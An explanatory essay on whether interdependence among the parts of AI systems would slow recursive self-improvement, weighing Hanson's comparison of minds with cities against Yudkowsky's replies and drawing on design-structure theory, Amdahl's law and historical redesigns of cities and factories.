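# Interdependence among components and the speed of recursive self-improvement

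## Recursive self-improvement and what it means for parts to be interdependent

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The speed of this process affects how dangerous it is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, which studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that a faster process would probably advance AI capabilities more than it would advance safety research or society's ability to respond.

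One reason to doubt that recursive self-improvement would be very fast is that the parts of an AI system may depend closely on one another. If they do, a change that improves one part may spoil several others, and a large redesign may break more than it fixes. The economist Robin Hanson has given the best-known version of this argument, in which he compares minds with cities. Judging the argument requires defining "part", "depend" and "slow", because each has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

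Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, and that some definitions would cover almost any technology that has ever contributed to its own improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says it has not achieved. Forethought uses it for everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fade. The broader sense better suits a question about interdependence, because the parts of a design depend on each other in the same way whoever tries to change them. It also fits *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the loop as a property of a whole research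 and development system, possibly including human researchers, rather than as something a lone AI agent does to itself.

### What an AI system might change

An AI system that takes part in building its successor could work on several different things, and the state of play differs for each.

The most literal kind of self-improvement is an AI system changing its own weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. It might do this by devising further training for itself, which Forethought counts among the possible feedback loops. At present, AI agents contribute less directly, by writing and running code for the engineers who oversee training. Anthropic describes Claude continuously improving later versions of Claude in an unspecified future year, if agents become capable enough to build and train models themselves.

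The ordinary software around a model's weights is often called a harness. It consists of the instructions, tools and memory that turn the model into a working agent. An AI system can edit a harness without retraining the model. AI systems already do a lot of software work at the companies that develop them. By Anthropic's own count, Claude writes most of the code the company merges.

The training recipe is the architecture, data, optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), settings and training stages used to produce a model. AI has contributed to this recipe on a small scale for about a decade. Forethought cites work from 2016 in which AI found better optimizers for neural networks, and work from 2022 in which it found a more efficient way to multiply matrices. More recently, AI agents have begun to run whole series of experiments to improve AI systems. According to Anthropic, Claude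 can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse than they are at choosing which goals to pursue.

Chips are the component furthest from the model. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish improving the quality of chips, which is mostly design work at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, from increasing their quantity, which requires factories. They expect AI to automate software research first, chip design next and chip production last, because software is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows. Much knowledge about chips, by contrast, passes from master to apprentice, and testing a new manufacturing technique requires physical experiments. The forecast is about full automation, so it allows for AI helping with chip design well before then.

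These targets also differ in generation time, the time the loop takes to get from one system to its improved successor. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new frontier model takes about three months, and that refinements after the main training take much less. New chip technology takes many months to reach factories and yield a useful number of chips, and new factories take years to build. The three-month figure for a model somewhat understates the delay, because researchers also need time to put the new model to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes this time by measuring the delay from a gain in capability until that gain raises research productivity.

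### Components and the links between them

A component is a part of a design that people or machines can change as a unit. In an AI system it might be an optimizer, a data mixture or a software module. It can also be a step in a process. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give the example of moving a box across a room, which a factory might first do with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. They also warn that the measured complexity of a design generally depends on how finely it is described. An engineer can describe a machine coarsely, as an electrical system and a fuel system, or finely, down to individual parts. A claim that AI systems are highly interdependent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the components.

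Interdependence is the degree to which changing one component alters how well other components work. *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) uses a closely related test for a single link, in which component A depends on component B if a change in B may force a change in A. A can depend on B without B depending on A. The choice between a combustion engine and an electric motor influences many later decisions about a car, while the choice between leather and cloth seats influences few. The effect can also be beneficial. Improving one component sometimes raises the gain from improving another, which economists call complementarity. The argument against fast self-improvement depends on harmful effects, in which a change that looks good by itself makes neighbouring components work worse.

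A modular design is one whose components interact mostly within small groups and only weakly between groups. Baldwin (2007), in *Where do transactions come from?*, illustrates it with a medieval smithy and kitchen of five workers each. Inside either establishment everyone passes materials or information to everyone else, but only one thing crosses from the smithy to the kitchen, a finished iron pot hook. Engineers display such patterns in a design structure matrix, a square grid with the same components along the rows and the columns. A mark means that a change in the column's component affects the row's component. Cutting the example down to two tasks on each side gives this matrix:

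| Affected component | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Change in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: forging the iron | x | x | | |
| B: finishing the hook | x | x | | |
| C: hanging the pots | | x | x | x |
| D: cooking the food | | | x | x |

The diagonal is marked because a change in a component always affects that component. The other marks form two blocks with a single link between them, where the finished hook (B) affects the hanging of the pots (C).

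For an interdependent design, suppose that A, B, C and D are four parts of a device that must all fit into one small casing, a case that Baldwin and colleagues describe. Any increase in the size of one part takes room from the other three:

| Affected component | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Change in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: first part in the casing | x | x | x | x |
| B: second part | x | x | x | x |
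| C: third part | x | x | x | x |
| D: fourth part | x | x | x | x |

The difference affects how easily someone can make an improvement. A smith who discovers a better way of heating iron can adopt it without consulting the cooks, provided that the hooks still come out in a size and shape the kitchen can use. In the casing, if the designer of part A makes it larger, the designers of B, C and D must revise their own parts, which may force a further change in A, and so on until all four parts fit. Baldwin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such cycles were a major cause of rework, delay and cost overruns. This is why people who study innovation are interested in modular designs. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004) recounts Herbert Simon's 1962 argument that complex systems tend to evolve faster when they can be decomposed into subsystems.

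Counting the marks in a matrix misses effects that travel along chains. In the smithy and kitchen, a change in forging (A) has no direct effect on cooking (D), but it could alter the finished hook, which could alter the hanging of the pots, which could alter the cooking. Baldwin and colleagues use a measure that includes such chains, the propagation cost, which is the average share of a system that a change in one component could reach, directly or indirectly. It is 100% for the matrix of the casing and 75% for the smithy and kitchen, which seems high for a modular design. It is that high because a change in either of the smithy's tasks could in principle reach all four tasks, while a change in the kitchen can reach only the kitchen's two. In practice, the agreed form of the hook protects the cooks, because a stable standard at the point of contact can stop a change from spreading where the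 measure counts it as possible.

Chains of dependencies matter a great deal in real software. Baldwin and colleagues compared an early version of the Mozilla browser suite with a large commercial program. The two had similar scores on a standard measure of direct links, 5.39 and 4.86. Yet a third of the Mozilla files belonged to one group in which every file depended, directly or through others, on every other file. The largest such group in the commercial program held 3.5% of its files. An engineer who looked only at direct links would have judged the two programs about equally easy to change.

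### Bottlenecks and sheer size

Interdependence is not the only reason why a complicated system might improve slowly. A bottleneck is a slow step that holds back the whole although nothing breaks when other steps change. The standard treatment is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by the factor

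1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with eight spent writing code and running experiments and two spent on human review. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, they take 0.8 weeks. The review still takes two, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and is only about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if coding and experiments took no time at all, the two weeks of review would limit the speedup to a factor of five. Similarly, Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as its staff began to produce much more code with Claude's help.

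In this example, the reviewers work as well as they did before, and the faster coding only helps, though less than one might have hoped. In an interdependent design, improving one part may make the whole worse, as when a better part A no longer leaves room for part B. The remedy for a bottleneck is to put more effort into the slow step, which helps more the faster everything else has become. Halving the review time would have made the original project 11% faster, but it makes the accelerated one 56% faster. Interdependence requires either changing several components together or loosening the links between them.

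The inputs to AI research could also be bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues list these inputs as human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running AI researchers. The feedback from capability to further progress weakens if an AI researcher can do only some parts of the research process, or if better ideas are of little use without more computing power to test them. This would be true even if the components of every AI system were perfectly modular. Evidence that AI research is short of computing power therefore does not support the argument from interdependence, although both suggest slower progress.

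The two can occur together, and one can produce the other. If every change to a system may disturb many components, reviewers have more to check and take longer. McNerney and colleagues use "bottleneck" for a component that improves slowly because every attempt to improve it disturbs many others. That slowness comes from the links between components, unlike the slowness of a reviewer who simply has too much to read.

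The number of components in a design does not determine how interdependent they are. If a design had a thousand components that each affected only themselves, its matrix would have marks only on the diagonal, and a thousand teams could work on it at once without getting in each other's way. The four parts in the casing are much harder to improve independently, though there are far fewer of them. In the mathematical model of McNerney and colleagues, the long-run rate of improvement depends on how difficult single components are to improve and how many have to improve together. It does not depend on the total number of components, though a larger number delays the point at which the long-run rate sets in. By the same reasoning, the enormous number of weights in a large AI model is not evidence that they are interdependent. To judge that, one would have to know what happens to the rest of the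 model when some of them change.

### Small steps, slow progress and progress that does not accelerate

People who doubt that self-improvement would be explosive may be making any of three separate claims. One is that it would come in small steps, with each change achieving little. Another is that it would be slow, with little improvement accumulating in a year. The third is that it would not accelerate, meaning that the time between improvements would not shrink.

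Improvements of the same small size can produce slow progress, fast progress at a steady pace, or progress that starts slowly and accelerates. If an AI project improves its system by 1% at each step and completes one step a year, the system takes about 70 years to become twice as good. A project that completes one such step every day has a system 38 times as good after a year, even though its pace never changes. In a third project, the first 1% step takes 30 days, but the improved system helps with the work, so each step takes 5% less time than the one before. This project completes 18 steps in the first year, for a gain of about 20%, and another 29 in the next six months. Large steps don't guarantee fast progress either, since a redesign that doubled a system's capability once a century would achieve less than improvements of 1% a year.

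The project with shrinking steps is a variant of a toy model by Ray Solomonoff from 1985, which Forethought retells. If AI did the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computing speed would halve the time to the next doubling: two years, then one, then six months, with infinitely many doublings within four years. Since every step doubles speed, all of the acceleration comes from the steps getting shorter. Forethought does not expect the time each step takes to approach zero, because training a model or building a chip factory will always take some time. Once the steps stop getting shorter, they no longer add acceleration. How much a system could gain before then remains an open question.

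Whether progress is accelerating also depends on how it is measured. In absolute units, the project that completes a step each day gains about 37 times as much on the last day of the year as on the first, so one could fairly say that it accelerates. Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring progress in recognisable increments, such as the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and say that it accelerates when each increment takes less time than the last. They note that progress could become much faster without accelerating in this sense if AI replaced human researchers, raised the pace once and then held it steady. Cunningham and colleagues show that even full automation of research need not lead to an explosion, because further ideas may become harder to find faster than machines become better at finding them. This contradicts Good, who thought that an explosion would "unquestionably"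 follow once machines could design better machines.

If large redesigns of AI systems nearly always fail, improvement must come in small steps. Many people who expect rapid progress would accept this. Anthropic describes most progress in AI as incremental: apart from a few rare ideas, such as the Transformer architecture of current language models, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The company therefore expects AI to speed up the work, because it considers Claude good at repeated trial and repair. To conclude that self-improvement is slow, one would also have to show that interdependence makes the small steps rare or nearly worthless. Ruling out acceleration would require showing that better AI systems could not find and test such steps sufficiently faster than their predecessors did.

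## Hanson's argument from cities

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, compared minds with cities in a short blog post, *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010). The title plays on "singularity", a popular name for runaway progress in machine intelligence. Almost all of the post is about New York, and minds come up only in the last paragraph.

Hanson starts with estimates that the land in and around New York City, not counting buildings, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. He reckons that the area held over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries in 2002. (His own figures give about 27%, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) In his view, most of this value comes from how the city is organised. People pay to be there because they expect to gain from dealing with the other people there. Anyone who could create the same expectation about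 empty land could sell that land for trillions.

New York also looks ripe for improvement. Much of its organisation dates from the days of horses and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why it works so well. To parody the fear that the first team to build a self-improving AI could take over the world, Hanson imagines that some brilliant people discover a mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a new one around the latest technology. Each improvement makes the city more attractive, which makes the next improvement more valuable. The profits pay for better theories and better cities, and finally for a war machine with which the theorists enslave everyone else. If this could happen, nothing would be more urgent than making sure that well-meaning people find the theory first.

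Hanson writes that nobody has this fear about cities, because nobody believes there is such a theory to find. Cities work well when a great many details are right. New technology allows better cities, but it arrives gradually, so no city suddenly becomes far better than the rest. Every change also has costs. Building on empty land may lower them, but that only helps a builder who already knows which changes are good. For the same reasons, Hanson is sceptical of an AI mind designed from a blank slate.

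### The premises, and one that is missing

The argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A mind consists of many parts that depend intricately on one another.
2. Most improvements to a mind come from getting many details right, and no compact theory supplies those details.
3. Nobody knows enough to choose a large number of good changes to such a system all at once.
4. Therefore minds, like cities, improve best by gradual change.

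If the parts of a mind were independent, a designer could make a hundred changes, test each one and keep those that helped. Interdependence prevents this because whether one change helps depends on the other changes made. A designer with a compact theory could work out the right combination in advance, but without one has to change a little at a time and see what happens. Hanson does not measure how interdependent minds are or how often large redesigns fail. His evidence is the comparison with cities, so the results of real city redesigns matter to his argument.

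This conclusion limits only the size of the steps. To conclude that self-improvement would be slow, one needs a further premise:

5. AI systems could not find, test and adopt small improvements much faster than people do.

To rule out acceleration as well, one would have to add that this does not change as the systems get better. Hanson's post contains neither claim, and he does not in general expect a slow future. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes Hanson's 2008 forecast that the next great change in the world economy would cut its doubling time to between a week and a month. Yudkowsky puts the present doubling time at roughly fifteen years. Hanson expected the speed to come from copying. If software could emulate a human brain, people could add workers as fast as they could build computers, even if nobody knew how to design a better mind. Someone can therefore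 accept the whole argument about cities and still expect explosive growth.

Hanson rejects a *local* explosion, in which one small team pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. His claim that no city suddenly becomes far better than the others is also comparative. It would still be true if every city improved quickly, as long as they all kept pace with one another.

He also concedes that links between parts can speed up improvement. In the post, the spiral in which each improvement raises the value of the next is part of the parody, but when Hanson explains why the story is absurd, he rejects the theory of cities and does not dispute the spiral. He had made the same point seriously more than a year earlier, in a late-2008 debate with Yudkowsky collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). There he describes tools that people use to improve other tools,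 and says that a set of tools can improve especially quickly when these cycles of improvement are short and the help is strong. He adds that such bursts usually run out soon, and that at most three in human history changed the growth rate of the world economy.

This is complementarity. Suppose that a city's value is the product of how well its transport and its housing work. A 10% improvement in transport raises the city's value by 10%. It also raises the value of a later 10% improvement in housing from 10% of the city's original value to 11%. The interdependence of transport and housing therefore makes improvements more valuable. Interdependence among the parts of a mind favours slow progress only if improving one part mostly makes the others work worse.

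### Hanson's later statements

Replying to readers under the post, Hanson discussed New Songdo, a city that South Korea planned from scratch. He wrote that investors are clearly willing to fund a whole new city and that its builders can collect much of the gain, but that people don't know how to make a dramatically better one. When a reader suggested that new architectures had caused sudden leaps, Hanson allowed that a few innovations have been unusually large, or "lumpy" in his words, but held that most innovation has come from many small gains.

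Another reader objected that AI designers can take bolder steps than city planners, because a new city requires moving millions of tons of matter and a new AI design requires moving very little. Hanson replied that an AI design is also worth nothing until it runs on hardware and many people bring their problems to it. That may be true of a successful design's value, but the reader's point was about how much is lost when a design fails. A planner who builds a bad city has lost an enormous sum. If an AI designer loses little by discarding a failed version and trying another, it matters much less that nobody can pick out the good changes in advance.

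Hanson returned to cities in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), in a list of fifteen reasons to doubt a local explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the list. Hanson writes that brains resemble ecosystems, bacteria, cities and economies, in that "architecture matters less than a mass of capable detail". He also claims that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to the performance of AI systems in sixty years of research. He now emphasizes the importance of detail and does not mention parts that depend on one another. These are different properties, since a system could have many important details that people can improve one by one without disturbing the rest. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his list less strongly than he suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

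Hanson gave a fuller account in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He said that a big idea usually needs many small matching insights before it works, which smooths out progress even in fields that have big ideas. This connects his two themes, because a new architecture may be better in principle, but people must adapt many other things to it before anyone sees the benefit. As evidence that large jumps are rare, he recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps made up only a small share of the total improvement. He also noted that the variation in citations among academic papers is about the same in every field, and that the most-cited papers get a fairly small share of all citations. Citations are weak evidence here because they measure how often researchers refer to an idea, not how much it improved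 anything.

AI Impacts asked Hanson what would change his mind, and he described an experiment. Researchers would build AI systems with different architectures, put different amounts of effort into each, and measure how much of the difference in performance came from the architecture. If it was about 10%, the architecture would be worth getting right but would not put anyone suddenly far ahead. If a better architecture made a system ten or a hundred times as good, a team that found one could suddenly be far ahead. Researchers could use this experiment to test the second premise, about details and theories.

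In the same interview Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He reached this estimate by asking experienced researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years and projecting the same pace forward. The estimate does not rely on interdependence. He said that such a projection holds only while the problems, the tools, the people and their incentives stay similar. Recursive self-improvement would replace the people who do the research, so the projection cannot supply the missing fifth premise.

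### Yudkowsky's replies

In 2008 Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expected an AI to improve itself from modest beginnings to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours. The book of the debate places Hanson's post about cities among posts from December 2008, but he wrote it over a year later. Yudkowsky's posts are therefore not answers to it, and his 2013 paper addresses Hanson's general position. Together, however, the posts and the paper contain a reply to every step of the argument.

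Yudkowsky agrees that minds have many interdependent parts. He denies that this would hold back an intelligent designer as it has held back evolution. Suppose that gene B is useful only to animals that already have gene A, and gene C only to those that have both. Natural selection cannot favour B until A is common, and it cannot favour C until both are. Each step is slow. A mutation that raises the fitness of its bearers by a fraction *s* takes about

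2 ln(*N*) / *s*

generations to spread through a population of *N* animals. Yudkowsky takes a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, which gives 768 generations. Three such mutations that did not depend on one another could spread at the same time. If each depended on the one before, they would need up to about 2,300 generations, or somewhat fewer because B can begin to spread before every animal has A. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with hundreds of parts that work together in a day. Yudkowsky's other example is the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has hardly ever produced because the half-finished versions are useless, while an engineer can picture the finished wheel and build it.

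This weakens the argument that interdependence makes change gradual, since people do introduce many matching parts at once. It is weaker evidence that they could do so in a mind. Programmers usually manage large designs by dividing them into modules, so that each decision affects only a few others. That might not be possible in a brain, or in an AI system whose parts all affect one another.

Yudkowsky disputes the premise that improvement is a matter of details by pointing to what he calls insight, meaning knowledge that makes a whole range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. In his debate with Hanson, he predicts a sudden jump when an AI understands the theory of AI as well as human researchers do. Hanson's best counterexample is Douglas Engelbart, whose team pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart set out to build tools that would help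 his team build better tools, and he had a good idea of what those tools should look like decades before most people did. Yet his team did not become radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, in addition to a few key ones. Yudkowsky could answer that Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains, while an AI would be rewriting the algorithms it thinks with.

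Yudkowsky's prediction of fast progress does not depend on a compact theory of minds. In one of his scenarios, programmers with little or no fundamental insight create a mind that is less clever than they are but much faster. This mind makes enough small improvements to reach the level of a very clever human, and only then works out how intelligence operates. This scenario can still begin even if Hanson is right that nobody will suddenly find a theory of minds.

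The premise that nobody knows enough to manage a large redesign describes today's designers. A self-improving AI would become a better designer, although the system it had to understand might also become more complicated. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that "increasing complexity will defeat the ability of the designer to make changes", and he calls it a fairy tale. He argues that progress would be smooth and gentle only if the difficulty rose at exactly the right rate, and he sees no reason for designers to run out of good changes at about the human level. This argument is more persuasive against smooth progress than against progress that stops early, which would require no such coincidence. Yudkowsky allows for that outcome too. For example, an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be applied to itself, but it gets faster only once.

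The missing premise is the one Yudkowsky attacks most directly, because he thinks a system that does its own research would find improvements at a growing rate. He gives the example of a $100 bond that pays 10% a year. An owner who spends the interest earns $500 over fifty years, while one who puts it into more bonds gains about $11,600. Reinvestment turns steady growth, *y* = *mt*, into exponential growth, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, in which a quantity grows in proportion to its size. He uses these equations to show why past rates of progress are a poor guide once research improves the researcher, though he does not think they can predict how a real AI would develop.

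Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that small steps need not become harder to find. Natural selection makes only small, blind changes to a brain. Still, getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If anything, brains seem to have improved faster over time. Yudkowsky calls this summary greatly oversimplified, and he grants that selection for intelligence may have become stronger, which would also have sped up improvement. Hanson, by contrast, thinks humans overtook other primates mainly because they could learn from one another, and that a human who grew up without culture would not be much better than a chimpanzee. If so, a small change in brains led to a large change in what people achieved, and the evolutionary record is weak evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind.

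Yudkowsky also objects to any argument from analogy, because different analogies give different answers. One person compares advanced AI to the arrival of farming, another to the steady improvement of computer chips, and a third to failed prophecies of a new world. He would prefer a causal model that has to fit all these histories at once. Hanson answered in the 2008 debate that new theories are far too easy to invent, and that we should trust only those that have already proved useful on familiar things. Both points count against using cities alone. Cities are familiar, but Hanson does not explain why they should be a better guide to AI than the other familiar systems people have proposed.

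Copying may be another reason why no city suddenly pulls far ahead. Yudkowsky observes that the spread of knowledge across borders keeps countries from pulling away from one another. His example is China, which could import what others had already discovered and was growing at about 8% a year while Australia grew at 3%. The same could apply to cities, which copy each other's sewers and subways. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, who could not borrow their genes. Whether one AI project could leave the others behind might then depend on how easily they can copy its improvements, regardless of how interdependent its parts are.

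### Allen's complexity brake and Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Two other writers come closer to supplying the premise that Hanson leaves out. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2011 that research on intelligence faces a "complexity brake". According to a summary quoted in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he held that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. This is a claim about the speed of progress, whereas Hanson's argument is about how much one can safely change at a time. Hanson's argument would still apply if understanding became no harder to gain, and Allen's would still apply if every part of a mind were independent, as long as the remaining discoveries were harder than the earlier ones. Allen's argument matters less if people can improve an AI system without understanding why it works.

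The same summary supports the brake with a study in which the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and then declined. This is weak evidence, because total patents can rise while patents per person fall. If patents per person fell by half while the population tripled, the total would still rise by 50%. The count also doesn't measure how valuable each patent is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down people's opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records a speaker who combines Allen's idea with interdependence. The speaker argues that improving one part of an interdependent system creates bottlenecks elsewhere, that science already uses exponentially more resources to produce steady output, and that self-improving AI would meet the same friction. Yudkowsky more or less accepts the observation about science, but he suspects a social cause, in which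 the average researcher contributes less as a field becomes more crowded. If he is right, AI researchers would escape the slowdown to the extent that they work together better than people do.

Lambert, an AI researcher, expects current language models to become central to AI research, and he expects large and disruptive changes within a few years. But he thinks progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve, because some of the gain is lost in each cycle of self-improvement. He gives three reasons.

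- **Narrow targets.** AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. The best human researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. In the later stages of training, Lambert reckons, over 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks.
- **Too many similar agents.** A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could find useful work for 300 of them every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions.
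- **Limited resources.** The leaders of an AI company decide who gets its computing power, and Lambert doubts that they would hand billions of dollars' worth to AI systems to use on their own.

Only Lambert's point about narrow targets concerns interdependence. It closely resembles Hanson's argument, because in both a change that looks good by one measure does damage elsewhere. Lambert's other two points describe bottlenecks. He bases all three on his experience of training models and offers no measurements of how much is lost on each turn.

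Lambert and Hanson also disagree about where progress comes from. Lambert expects AI to become extremely good at small, steady improvements, but doubts that these will add up to the new paradigms he thinks further progress requires. Hanson holds that small improvements account for most progress in almost every field. If Hanson is right, and AI becomes as good at small improvements as Lambert expects, AI systems would be taking over the kind of work that matters most, which would be a reason to expect fast progress.

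## How large redesigns have gone in cities and technologies

Hanson expects large redesigns of cities to go badly because so many details have to be right together. We can check this against the few cases where a fire or the fall of an empire made a whole district or network of towns start again, and against cases where engineers deliberately rearranged factories, machines or software. These cases can show what made a redesign slow or expensive, and whether the cause was interdependence or something more particular to cities, such as buildings that last for generations and belong to thousands of different people. Researchers chose the cases for being striking, so they aren't evidence of how often large redesigns fail.

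### Cities with many owners

In November 1872 a fire destroyed a large part of downtown Boston and killed 13 people. Boston was growing quickly, but owners had been slow to replace many buildings from when the city was smaller and poorer. According to the American Economic Association's *How the Great Fire of 1872 helped Boston grow* (2017), even a splendid new building might not earn much extra rent if the buildings around it were in disrepair.

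Suppose a grand building costs $10,000 more than a plain one. It adds $8,000 to the value of its plot if the neighbouring buildings are shabby, and $12,000 if they are also grand. Nobody wants to build the first grand one, because its owner would lose $2,000. If all the owners build grandly at once, each gains $2,000. Because the buildings are complements, a single improvement is unprofitable but a large simultaneous one is worthwhile.

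Hornbeck and Keniston (2017), in *Creative Destruction*, studied whether the fire had ended a deadlock of this kind. They found that earlier fires that burned single buildings typically had not raised the value of the land under those buildings, which makes sense if one owner rebuilt and the neighbours did not. After the great fire, land values rose within a year, both on the burned plots and in nearby unburned blocks. They estimate the increase at about $13 million, slightly more than the $12 million that the destroyed buildings had been worth. They also estimate that by 1882 buildings in the burned area were worth 67% more than they would have been without the fire.

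The difference between $13 million and $12 million is too small to rely on much in an estimate of this kind, and the comparison leaves out the deaths. But even if the true gain was much smaller, rebuilding many plots together produced a gain that rebuilding them one at a time had not.

Nobody designed the new district as a whole. Each owner chose a building expecting the neighbours to build well too. Attempts at planning mostly failed. The bootmakers did not all move to one street, and most landowners refused to give up land for wider streets. Boston therefore supports Hanson's doubts about planners but not his preference for gradual change. The owners needed to act at the same time, and they did so without a theory of cities. Their main obstacle had been that each owner paid the whole cost of a new building but shared the benefit with the neighbours. A single owner of the district would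 have received all the benefits and, on these estimates, could have made a small gain by pulling down the old buildings.

Moving a town is harder than replacing its buildings. *Resetting the Urban Network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2014) compares the fates of towns in Roman Britain and Roman France. Both networks of towns had grown up around roads that the Roman army used. In the Middle Ages the roads decayed and ships improved, so towns did better if they had access to the sea, directly or by a navigable river.

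Many French towns survived the fall of the western Roman Empire. In Britain, the number of occupied rooms in private buildings in 16 major towns fell by about 90% between the early fourth and early fifth centuries, and the towns did not function from about 450 to 600. When towns grew again in Britain, they often grew in better places. Medieval British towns were roughly two and a half times as likely as Roman ones to have access to the sea, while in France there was little change. Today, 16 of France's 20 largest cities are near the sites of Roman towns, compared with 3 of Britain's.

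French towns stayed where they were because people want to live and trade where others already do. A merchant who moved alone to a better site would have left his customers behind. Michaels and Rauch calculate that if every French town with at least 5,000 people in 1200 had been on a site with sea access, these towns would have held 23–29% more people by 1800. For Britain, the figure is only 2–6%. Some of the landlocked French towns were within 25 kilometres of a site with sea access, and moving only those would have raised France's urban population by about 10–12%. These estimates assume that sea access caused the faster growth of the towns that had it.

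People recovered part of the loss by digging canals, a smaller change that gave towns a new link to the sea without moving them. French canals begun between 1200 and 1800 now extend for more than 1,880 kilometres, and landlocked towns that eventually got a canal grew faster in the long run. *Bad Locations* (2018), the Economic History Society's summary of the published study, cites the expense of these canals as further evidence that access to water was valuable.

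French towns did not move to better sites in over a thousand years of gradual change, even when those sites were close by. This counts against the view that an interdependent system improves best by small steps. British towns did move, but only after urban life had collapsed for a century and a half, so their history is not a good argument for large redesigns either. Smaller disasters seldom move towns. Michaels and Rauch cite several studies in which cities recovered quite quickly from wars and epidemics. As with the single fires in Boston, replacing one part changed little while everything around it stayed the same.

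A government that builds on nearly empty land avoids most of these obstacles. Brazil began building Brasília in 1956 and made it the capital in 1960. There were few owners to persuade and no old streets to work around, so the interdependence of a city's parts did not prevent fast construction. It is much less clear that the result was better than an ordinary city. The planners expected about 500,000 residents, and most people in the Federal District now live in towns that grew up around the planned area. Hanson's remark that nobody knows how to design a dramatically better city applies to Brasília as well as New Songdo. Brazil also had no way to build ten versions of its capital and keep the best.

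### Factories and the electric motor

American manufacturers took decades to reorganise their factories around electric motors, even though a factory usually has one owner, who can redesign it without the neighbours' agreement. In the older system, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

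This arrangement linked almost everything in the building. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work would have gone faster in another order. The roof had to be strong enough to carry the shafts. All the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even if few machines were in use. One breakdown could stop a whole room or factory.

Factories began using electric motors in about 1883. At first, most took the simplest approach, replacing the steam engine with a motor and keeping the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some manufacturers went further and adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. They could now lay out separate workshops more freely and shut down the ones they were not using. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the fuel saving was less than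 1% of the total.

The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space the shafts had filled, and move one machine without disturbing the rest. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Devine attributes these gains to unit drive. The figures came from companies that chose to adopt the new system and describe it at engineering meetings, so the average factory may have gained less.

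Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. David (1990) estimates that the rise from about 5% to 50% took roughly two decades. These figures overstate how quickly factories were redesigned, because they include motors that merely turned old shafts. Engineers were still defending group drive, in which one motor powers several machines through a shared shaft, in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its long shafts until 1962.

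David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption of electric power in factories before the 1920s largely to old plants that still worked and would have been unprofitable to replace. Electricity was also relatively expensive until power companies' rates fell substantially after 1914. Neither explanation involves failed redesigns. Companies building new factories could adopt a new layout immediately, as the Keating Wheel Company did in 1897 with workshops in six wings at right angles to its main building. Driving those wings with belts from a central engine would have been very awkward.

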